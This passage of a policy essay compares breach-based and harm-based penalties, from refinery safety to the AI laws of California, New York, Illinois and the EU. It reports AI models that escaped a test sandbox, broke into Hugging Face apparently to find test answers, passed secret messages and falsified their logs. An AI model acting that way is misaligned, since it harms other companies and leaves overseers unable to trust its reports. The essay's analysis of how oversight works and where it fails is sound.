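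The 2009 fines were for safety violations rather than for harm, but they came four and a half years after the explosion. The 2005 fine had evidently not been enough to make BP fix everything it had promised to. The later settlement probably achieved more, because it also committed BP to spending at least $500 million on safety at the refinery, roughly ten times what it paid for the uncorrected hazards.

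Liability didn't prevent the explosion either, although BP was rich enough to pay. The company set aside about $2 billion for victims' claims, nearly a hundred times the 2005 fine. Liability probably failed to deter BP because it misjudged the risk.

OSHA had a suitable rule, found the breach and began to punish it before the harm occurred, but it then withdrew the citation and settled without getting the equipment replaced. A modest fine in 1992, doubled every year until the refinery connected its drums to a flare, might have done more than all the later fines together.

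### Fewer injuries and the same risk of disaster

After the explosion, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its process safety was acceptable. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions involving dangerous materials. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts, strained backs and vehicle accidents.

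Injury rates and the risk of a catastrophe can move in opposite directions. Suppose a refinery has 50 injuries a year and a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of an explosion. To please its inspectors, it moves part of its maintenance budget from pressure valves to handrails and protective gloves. Injuries fall to 40 a year, which looks like a success, but the annual chance of an explosion doubles to 1 in 500.

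BP had the same problem again in 2010. On 20 April, executives from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, visited the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an accident that kept anyone off work. The rig exploded that evening, killing 11 people.

The studies of American workplaces can't show that inspections prevent disasters, because they measure injuries, and a 9 per cent fall in those is compatible with almost any change in the risk of an explosion. Road studies provide better evidence, because the same drunk driver might hit a lamp post or a bus full of children. Keeping that driver off the road prevents both accidents, so a fall in ordinary crashes is reasonable evidence of a fall in the worst ones.

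Disasters are usually too rare for researchers to measure directly whether fines prevent them. Suppose 100 refineries each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophic explosion every year, and a new system of fines halves the risk. The chance of a decade without an explosion would be 61 per cent with the fines and 37 per cent without them, so a regulator could conclude very little from such a decade about whether the fines had worked.

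The evidence about compliance carries over to catastrophes better than the evidence about injuries. Shimshack and Ward measured whether mills stayed within their limits, and Johnson measured violations of safety rules. In both cases, companies complied more after seeing another company punished, and there is no obvious reason why managers would respond to that threat only when the rule concerned a common accident. Whether compliance prevents a disaster depends on the rule. At Texas City, for example, full compliance with OSHA's ladder rules would not have made the drums any safer.

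### What to measure instead

To find out whether penalties reduce the risk of a disaster, regulators can count the events that tend to come before one. The Chemical Safety Board found that the drum involved in the Texas City refinery explosion had released flammable material in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004. Such incidents counted towards the refinery's injury rate only if someone was hurt.

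After the explosion the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, developed a standard for counting such warnings, which it published in 2010. It has four levels:

- large leaks of dangerous material;
- smaller leaks;
- occasions when a safety system had to step in, for example when a relief valve opened or a tank went past its safe limit;
- lapses in routine, such as overdue inspections or repairs.

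Events at the lower levels are more common, so counting them gives a quicker answer. If the 100 refineries each had ten small leaks a year, halving that number would prevent 500 leaks in the first year, which is too large a drop to put down to chance. But events further down the list are less closely linked to disaster, and overdue paperwork may have nothing to do with the next explosion.

Nuclear regulators also estimate how close a near miss came to disaster. Engineers list the safety systems that would still have had to fail, then combine the estimated probabilities of those failures. For Davis-Besse, the NRC put the chance of reactor core damage at roughly 6 in 1,000. It had already given the plant a "red" finding, its most serious grade, in 2003. Adding up such estimates across all reactors gives a rough yearly measure of risk, even when no reactor has an accident. The method works less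 well for failures that engineers did not think to list.

If officials fine companies for having too many warnings, companies may hide them, as they do other violations. Better recording can also make statistics misleading. In the late 1980s, OSHA imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large factories for keeping poor injury records. Levine told Congress that the injury rates reported by very large factories then more than doubled. The factories were recording injuries more fully rather than becoming twice as dangerous, but anyone judging OSHA by these rates would have thought its fines had made factories less safe.

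Levine and colleagues avoided this problem by using insurance claims instead of the companies' own injury logs. A refinery regulator could similarly rely on automatic instrument readings or its own tests. Inspectors might arrive unannounced, choose 20 relief valves at random and test whether each opens at the right pressure. The share that failed would be a measure of danger that the company had little chance to manipulate beforehand.

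## Breach-based penalties in frontier AI law and their first tests

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now face breach-based penalties. California has been able to fine them since January 2026 and the European Union since August, and New York and Illinois will be able to from January 2027. These laws are too new to have produced statistics like those economists have gathered on paper mills and police checkpoints, but two episodes at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, have already tested California's law.

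### What each law punishes

California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large frontier developer that:

- fails to publish or send a document the law requires, such as its safety framework;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to follow its own safety framework.

The fine depends on how severe the violation was and can't exceed $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

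*California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review, leaves out the last of the statute's four grounds for penalties. That ground is probably the most important, because it makes a company's promises enforceable in court.

A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty section doesn't apply to them.

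The California Assembly analysis lists several late changes to the bill, including a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and an exemption for false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

New York reduced its fines in the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. The amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold.

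Besides the attorney general's fines, a New York state office will be able to charge large developers $1,000 for each day that the disclosure statement they must file with it is missing or contains false information they have failed to correct, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. This fixed penalty is easy to enforce because nobody has to judge how dangerous the omission was, but a developer that ignored the rule for a year would owe only $365,000. The state's Department of Financial Services also gains power to write and enforce further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

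Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modelled on the other two. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the maximum fines match New York's, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The main addition is an independent audit, which will be compulsory from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

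The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Commission can fine them for failing to do so even if no one has been hurt. It can also fine a provider for withholding information it has requested or for giving false information. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

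| Law | Who can impose or seek the fine | Maximum | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Attorney general; a state office for disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for disclosure statements | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
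| European Union, AI Act | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2026 |

### What a million dollars can deter

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion could gain $50 million by releasing a model a month early, without the safety tests its framework promises. That is about 6 per cent of its monthly revenue, which seems plausible for a company racing its rivals. Under SB 53, the fine for a single violation is at most $1 million, so the developer would come out at least $49 million ahead even if it were certain to be fined. To take back the whole gain, the attorney general would have to prove 50 violations and win the maximum fine for each, compared with five under the earlier $10 million cap.

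The size of the penalty therefore depends heavily on how courts count violations, which the penalty section doesn't explain. If a developer runs a model for 90 days without a safeguard it promised, a court might find one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million, or one for each day, with a maximum total of $90 million. The early release would be well worth the risk of a fine under the first reading, but not under the second.

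The $1 million cap is better suited to deterring paperwork violations. Publishing a framework or filing an incident report costs a large company very little, so a fine of up to $1 million is a strong reason to do it, unless disclosure would cost the company far more.

Publicity might deter some violations that a fine alone would not. When the American workplace regulator publicised its fines, nearby employers improved mainly where unions were strong, which suggests that the publicity has to reach people with some power over the company. AI developers have few unions, but they depend on engineers who could easily work elsewhere. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A court ruling that their employer had broken its safety promises might matter to them even if the fine had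 little effect on the company's finances.

The European maximum fine could deter a violation on its own. For the same developer, 3 per cent of turnover is $300 million, so the threat of that fine would deter the early release if the chance of paying it were above one in six. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion.

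Even so, 3 per cent of a year's turnover is only about 11 days' revenue, and a regulator may impose a much smaller fine. In 2026 the Commission announced a fine of €890 million on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. That is under 0.3 per cent of Alphabet's turnover, less than a tenth of what Article 101 would allow. At the same rate, the $10 billion developer would pay less than $30 million and would still profit from releasing the model early.

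### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. This rating meant OpenAI thought the model might help someone do serious damage through cyberattacks.

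Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore the law. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework required extra safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

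OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and it had explained this in the safety report published with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in testing, although it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an older and weaker OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find the wording ambiguous.

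Nobody claimed that the model had hurt anyone, so this was as clean a test of a breach-based penalty as California is likely to get. It also tested the weakness that critics expect in rules that let companies write their own plans. A developer can make a promise, find it inconvenient when a model is ready, and then say the promise meant something narrower. OpenAI may well have intended the narrower meaning all along. But it published its clarification with the model instead of amending the framework first, which makes its explanation harder to distinguish from an excuse.

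If courts accepted any defensible reading of a framework, developers would have good reason to write vague ones. It would be better to hold a company to what an informed outsider would have understood its framework to mean before the release. The good-faith exemption wouldn't obviously prevent this, because it covers false statements, and the penalty section has no similar exemption for a company that breaks its framework by honestly misreading it. An honest mistake could still lead to a smaller fine, since the amount depends on severity.

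The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not comment on possible investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. California does not appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then, or to have sued or fined anyone under SB 53 by early December 2026.

Prosecutors often have good reasons to keep an investigation quiet, but their silence has left other developers guessing whether OpenAI's reading was acceptable. A short published decision, even one that cleared the company, would have shown them how precisely they have to keep their promises.

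SB 53 also does little about a developer that changes its promises before it would break them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a very low floor, because a company can adopt whatever plan it likes and revise it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as certain dangers approached. Competition explains this at least as well as fear of a $1 million fine does, but a law that punishes only broken promises gives cautious lawyers another reason to recommend that companies make fewer.

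### An incident that nobody had to report

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agent was its own. OpenAI had been testing how well some of its models, including one not yet released, could hack in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Without being told to, the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

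This seems like the kind of warning a reporting law should catch. But California's definition of a reportable incident, which New York and Illinois share, mostly requires actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Only the category for models that deceive their developers could cover a break-in that injured nobody.

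Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the conditions for this category and found each of them open to argument:

- **The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer.** The models had got round OpenAI's restrictions, but in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide it.
- **This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** OpenAI was running an evaluation, but it had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to see whether the models would deceive anyone.
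- **The deception must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.** This is the hardest condition to meet, since the financial damage was limited and a long way from mass casualties.

KQED read the second condition as excluding the incident. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deception itself.

State officials decided that the law didn't apply. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the incident "did not meet the threshold". Later that month two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation of the incident. Mission Local reports that they found the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. These findings make the first condition much easier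 to satisfy than when Snow spoke. The third is still debatable, though it seems reasonable to count software escaping a secure environment, breaking into another company and falsifying logs as a sign of increased risk.

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the definition is circular. Officials often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or how much danger that revealed, until they have the information a report is supposed to provide. A company that would rather not report can settle both questions in its own favour, and nobody outside the company knows enough to disagree. Even if it reports, the law requires little more than a date and a short summary.

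Raising California's maximum fine, even to $1 billion, would not have helped here, because OpenAI could not be fined for withholding a report it wasn't required to make.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins soon afterwards, and SB 53 didn't cover those either. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

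### California investigates

In September 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the incident, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at the company. Bonta said developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to make sure their models don't carry out cyberattacks, including during testing, but he did not accuse OpenAI of violating SB 53.

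OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information and had strengthened its safeguards since the incident, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, are also seeking information about the break-in, and that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI developers.

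The Californian investigation counts as enforcement before harm only if "harm" means a catastrophe of the size defined in SB 53. Hugging Face had already suffered a break-in and had to deal with the consequences, so from its point of view the state acted late. But no such catastrophe had happened, so an investigation that led OpenAI and its rivals to secure their test environments would still come before the harm that the law is mainly about.

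The type of penalty, if there is one, will depend on the charge. If Bonta finds that OpenAI ignored its own safety framework during the test, a fine for that would be breach-based and subject to the $1 million cap. This would be true even though investigators came only after a break-in, just as inspectors came to the letting agency in Hastings only after a fire. A lawsuit under some other law for the damage to Hugging Face would be harm-based. Bonta has not announced a charge, so both are still possible.

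The case is a discouraging example of detection, though. Hugging Face noticed the intruder and shut it out, OpenAI publicly identified its source, and the state learned of it from reports afterwards. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May. An inspector who had seen the records of that activity at the time could have asked about the test environment before the break-in.

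The subpoena may still reveal what OpenAI knew and what it did about it, which matters most for a breach-based penalty. METR and Redwood Research could not establish this. OpenAI gave them access to a period of only 18 days, from late June to mid-July, and they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They had less leverage than the attorney general and had to accept those terms, because OpenAI was not required to give them any access.

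OpenAI told the public more than California required, and several governments are now asking it for documents. KQED points out that a developer's silence doesn't prove it has had no similar incidents, and Arnold and Llerena warn that voluntary reporting exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than secretive ones. A rival company's general counsel might conclude that OpenAI should have kept quiet. If Bonta does find a violation, a lower fine in recognition of the disclosure would be sensible, provided it still exceeded what OpenAI saved by the breach. However, the $1 million cap leaves little room for a reduction.

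### Trust first, verification later

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until after the governor signed it. The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. These would include a model getting past another company's security and exposing its confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* gives the cynical interpretation that the request lets OpenAI advertise how powerful its unreleased models are. The change would be worth making whatever the motive, since the models a company tests internally are often more capable than the ones it sells and may run with fewer safeguards.

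Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the break-ins with an executive order on 18 September. It told state officials to bring in experts and recommend changes to the law, including whether to require reporting of loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). The order itself did not expand anyone's duty to report. The officials and experts were also to consider placing independent inspectors inside AI companies and having outsiders verify the companies' safety frameworks. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* gives 16 November as the deadline for the recommendations.

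Newsom had already signed two laws on auditing that month. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 813 sets up a system for independent audits of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. California has not yet decided whether frontier developers must hire these auditors.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, gives the best account of SB 53's purpose. The law is meant to produce evidence so that lawmakers can avoid locking in the wrong precautions or acting too late. Developers are trusted to design their own safety practices and publish their reasons for them, and public bodies are responsible for checking what the developers say.

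On this view the fines exist mainly to make companies disclose documents, and $1 million may be enough for that. But if SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence, its failure to cover the most informative accident of its first year is serious. The law also took effect without any requirement for an outside audit, and seven months later the chair of the responsible committee didn't know whether companies were obeying it.

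Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers list several choices that California still has to make, such as which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. For the last of these, Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report anything that ought to change an outsider's view of the danger, such as an unexpected ability or a security failure, whether or not it did any harm. To keep this manageable, a developer could send a brief notice at once and a full account after dealing with the emergency, while less urgent matters could wait for a regular report. An agency would adjust the list of reportable events as people learned which ones were worth knowing about.

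A wider duty would produce some useless reports, and officials would need scarce expertise to spot the important ones. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so the state and the companies it supervises are hiring from the same small group.

### Brussels prefers to talk

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, which has much stronger powers than any American state has under its frontier AI law. The office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a risk, all without waiting for an incident.

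So far the AI Office has relied mostly on conversation. Before its powers took effect, it held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers about how to assess and reduce the risks from their models. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as a "first tool of choice" and says they would continue after 2 August and might intensify. The AI Office may use its formal powers where dialogue isn't sufficient. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had fined anyone under Article 101.

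Four months without a fine under the AI Act is not evidence that the law is weak. Christoph compares it with the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms whose main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but platforms began to take the law more seriously once they saw the Commission demand information and publish preliminary findings.

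A private dialogue has no such effect on other companies. At the American paper mills, a fine on one mill improved its neighbours' behaviour, while warnings without a financial penalty had no detectable effect. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, which supervises so few companies that it can talk to all of them and doesn't have to fine one to influence the rest. But each company still has to believe that a fine will follow if the talks fail.

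Under the AI Act, if a provider under investigation offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during a dialogue with the Commission, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph thinks this could be powerful if the Commission uses it early and openly. It would also avoid some of the trouble over GPT-5.3-Codex, because officials could insist on clear wording before accepting a commitment.

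The Commission also plans to treat companies differently according to how cooperative they are. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, but Meta has not. Signatories can expect the Commission to trust them more, while other companies can expect more requests for information. This resembles Harrington's scheme of a lenient group and a strict group, but companies enter the lenient group by signing a document rather than by passing an inspection, as Harrington proposed.

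The AI Office has few staff for this work. According to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 enforcement staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

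Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, wants the AI Office to concentrate its staff on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. If ten companies qualified, the current compliance and safety teams would have about seven people for each, though both teams have other work. Seven people might be enough to read a company's test results carefully, but a long court case against even one company would stretch them.

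Political pressure may be harder to fix than staffing. After the Commission announced its fine on Google, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned it of serious consequences. Most of the companies the AI Office would have to fine are also American. Touzet and other campaigners had urged the Commission to use its new powers early, partly for this reason, since a law's credibility depends on somebody eventually paying a penalty. Touzet expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. That period ends at the beginning of February 2027.

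## Actors whom a penalty will not stop

Even if regulators fine companies promptly, some actors who could cause a catastrophe will still break safety rules. Penalising the breach instead of the harm deters companies that could pay a fine but not the damages from a disaster. It is a much weaker deterrent for a company that would gain more from the breach than any fine could take away, or one with almost nothing left to lose. It does not deter a government that no court can punish, or a person who never expects to be caught.

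In June 2026 Anthropic was approaching a valuation of $1 trillion, and OpenAI's stood at $862 billion, according to The New Republic. Suppose a developer expects to be worth $1 trillion if it wins the race to build the most capable AI, and nothing if it loses. Suppose also that releasing a model without the safety tests it promised would raise its chance of winning from 20 to 21 per cent. That increase is worth $10 billion to the developer, so a fine would have to exceed that amount to deter it, even if the developer were certain to pay it. This is more than 30 times the maximum European fine for a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion.

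A much larger fine might also fail if the developer has to pay only after the race is over. The developer would be bankrupt if it lost, so it would pay only if it won, when it could easily afford to. With a 21 per cent chance of winning, the expected cost of a $40 billion fine would be only $8.4 billion, which is less than the developer gains from the breach. The state may therefore be unable to set a penalty large enough to deter it.

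A company close to bankruptcy may be impossible to deter even if it gains very little from a breach. Suppose it has $2 million left and would save $5 million by leaving out a safety measure. It can't lose more than $2 million, whatever the fine. Penalties for breaches can deter some companies that are too poor for liability to deter, but only if they own at least as much as they gain from the breach. This company also couldn't afford the safety measure, so no threat could make it comply.

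Nobody can impose the penalty on a government project. California's attorney general can't fine a foreign army, and a government that builds a dangerous system in secret is unlikely to prosecute itself. Raising the fine changes nothing when there is no chance of having to pay it. Theft can also put a model beyond the law's reach. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the files of American models. He suggests that Congress could make companies fix their security before they train anything more powerful.

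Other people are within the law's reach but ignore it. Deterrence depends on how likely people think punishment is, so a penalty won't deter an engineer who is sure nobody will check the logs, even if the real chance of punishment is one in three. Publicity about past penalties can correct that belief, and Shavell suggests raising the real chance by paying more rewards to whistleblowers. But some people don't consider the odds at all. A developer who believes that humanity will be safe only if their own company builds the technology first might accept going to prison.

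### Taking away more than money

A state can threaten to revoke a company's licence as well as fine it. A company that loses its licence loses its future profits as well as the money it has now, and for the developer in the race this means losing the prize. If skipping the tests carried a 10 per cent chance that regulators would permanently bar it from the market, the developer would expect to lose about $21 billion, twice what it gains by skipping them.

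The threat of closure works only if companies believe it. Closing a large developer would hurt its employees and customers, and a government that used its models might refuse to close it. The threat of suspension is easier to believe, and a suspension can still be expensive, as the two-year shutdown of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant was. Neither threat adds much deterrence for a company that is about to fail, because it has few future profits to lose.

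Personal penalties for executives can work against a company with no assets, since its directors may still have houses and savings. They can also help in a race between developers. An executive with 0.1 per cent of the developer's shares would gain about $10 million from a breach worth $10 billion to the company, so a personal fine somewhat above $10 million could be enough to deter them. A founder with 10 per cent would gain $1 billion and be much harder to deter. Companies may also insure their executives or repay their fines, unless the law forbids it.

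Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. He wants to hold Altman personally liable for failing to put safeguards in ChatGPT, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). The suit alleges deception and harm to Floridians, so it doesn't test a penalty for a breach alone. If it succeeded, though, executives at other companies would have reason to worry about their own money.

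Prison can deter people who have no money to lose. Shavell would use fines first, up to everything the offender owns, because a fine only moves money from one person to another, while imprisonment uses up resources. Unlike a fine, prison also keeps offenders from repeating the offence while they are inside.

A company's decision may pass through so many people that prosecutors can't show who knew about the danger. Prison also gives people a stronger reason than a fine does to hide a mistake, so it is best kept for deliberate breaches and lying to inspectors.

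### Stopping the act instead

Shavell concludes that when sanctions are too weak to deter an act, the state should consider preventing it directly. If officials would rarely catch people who pollute a reservoir, a fence may protect the water better than any fine. If a company with few assets could do enormous damage, a court order to stop may work better than the threat of a financial penalty.

Prevention is sometimes cheap, as with the fence, but it can be extremely expensive, as in Shavell's example of putting a police officer in every car to stop bad driving. Prevention also requires the state to know what is dangerous before anyone has done it. If officials can't tell which people carrying guns will threaten somebody, they have to ban carrying guns or wait until someone brandishes one. A ban restricts many people who would have done no harm.

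Suppose a regulator delays 20 AI models by three months each to find the one that is dangerous. Each delay costs $100 million, so together they cost $2 billion. If the dangerous model had a 1 per cent chance of causing a $400 billion catastrophe, finding it prevents $4 billion of expected harm, and the delays are worthwhile. If the regulator had to delay 50 models to find it, the delays would cost $5 billion and would not be worthwhile.

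A fence stops even a polluter who doesn't know the law, but an order to stop, like a refused licence, needs a penalty to enforce it. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, combines such an order with penalties. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", and that the government could impose civil or criminal penalties if the company didn't comply.

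An order still works better than a general rule, because officials are already watching the company and can prove disobedience more easily than they can prove that a test was inadequate. This raises the chance of punishment, but the penalty still has to outweigh the gain. The closest thing to a barrier against a foreign government is withholding the computer chips needed to train AI, which slows a project but may not stop one that can get chips elsewhere.

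### The order that withdrew two models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against hacking. Three days later the US Commerce Department told it to stop giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

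The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, feared that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia would use Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government also believed that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards.

Lutnick's reported reason was a danger, not a broken safety rule. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release. A penalty for breaking rules does not apply in such a case, but an order can respond to a danger that appears after a company has done everything the rules require.

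The order did rely on a penalty, however. Lutnick wrote that failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and Anthropic, which had much to lose, began removing access the same day. The same letter would not have deterred a thief who already had a copy of the model.

Stopping the models also stopped much harmless use. Anthropic objected, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), to recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people over one narrow weakness. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them too. If so, the order prevented very little. Officials may have known more than they shared, but the government didn't publish the letter or its evidence, so outsiders couldn't judge.

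The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had never before treated access to an AI model as an export, and that its earlier advice on remote access to software suggested it was not one. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told Congress that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

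Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the licence requirement entirely on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards by then. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere.

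The order may have influenced other companies. On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of trusted partners. But a company that wants to avoid an order has to know what would provoke one. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that in October the administration still hadn't published its framework for reviewing models. Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that a series of such orders can become a rule without the public consultation that rules normally get.

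### Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI

In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, Uthmeier, asked a state court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. The injunction would bar the company from developing any new AI model without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Altman had recently joined other AI leaders in calling for slower development. Uthmeier wrote that the defendants had asked the government to "tie them to the mast", as Ulysses had his sailors do so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

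The comparison with Ulysses is fair in that a developer in a race may want to slow down but be afraid to do it alone. But Ulysses had no competitors, whereas an injunction against OpenAI would leave its rivals free to continue. If a less careful company then took the lead, the order could increase the danger. A judge would also have to make a difficult technical decision before a full trial had tested the evidence.

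OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. A voluntary pause can prevent as much as a court order while it lasts, but the company decides when to end it. Under an injunction, OpenAI would risk punishment for contempt of court if it resumed training too early.

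### What Anthropic wants now

In 2024 Anthropic asked California to rely on liability after a catastrophe, with little enforcement beforehand. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting regulators block a frontier developer from training a model, using it internally or releasing it if the risk was unacceptable, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

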